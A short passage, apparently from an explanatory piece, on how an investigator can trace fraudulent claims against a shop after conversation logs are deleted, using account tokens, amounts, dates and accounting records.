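When attackers vary their wording, the investigator has to rely on their behaviour. After the conversations are deleted, the investigator can still use the customer and order tokens, amounts and dates to find a group of accounts that always claim just under the limit, but not to recover what the attacker wrote. If the attack ended more than a year before anyone noticed it, the shop will have deleted those fields too, and the payments in its accounting records may be the only evidence left.
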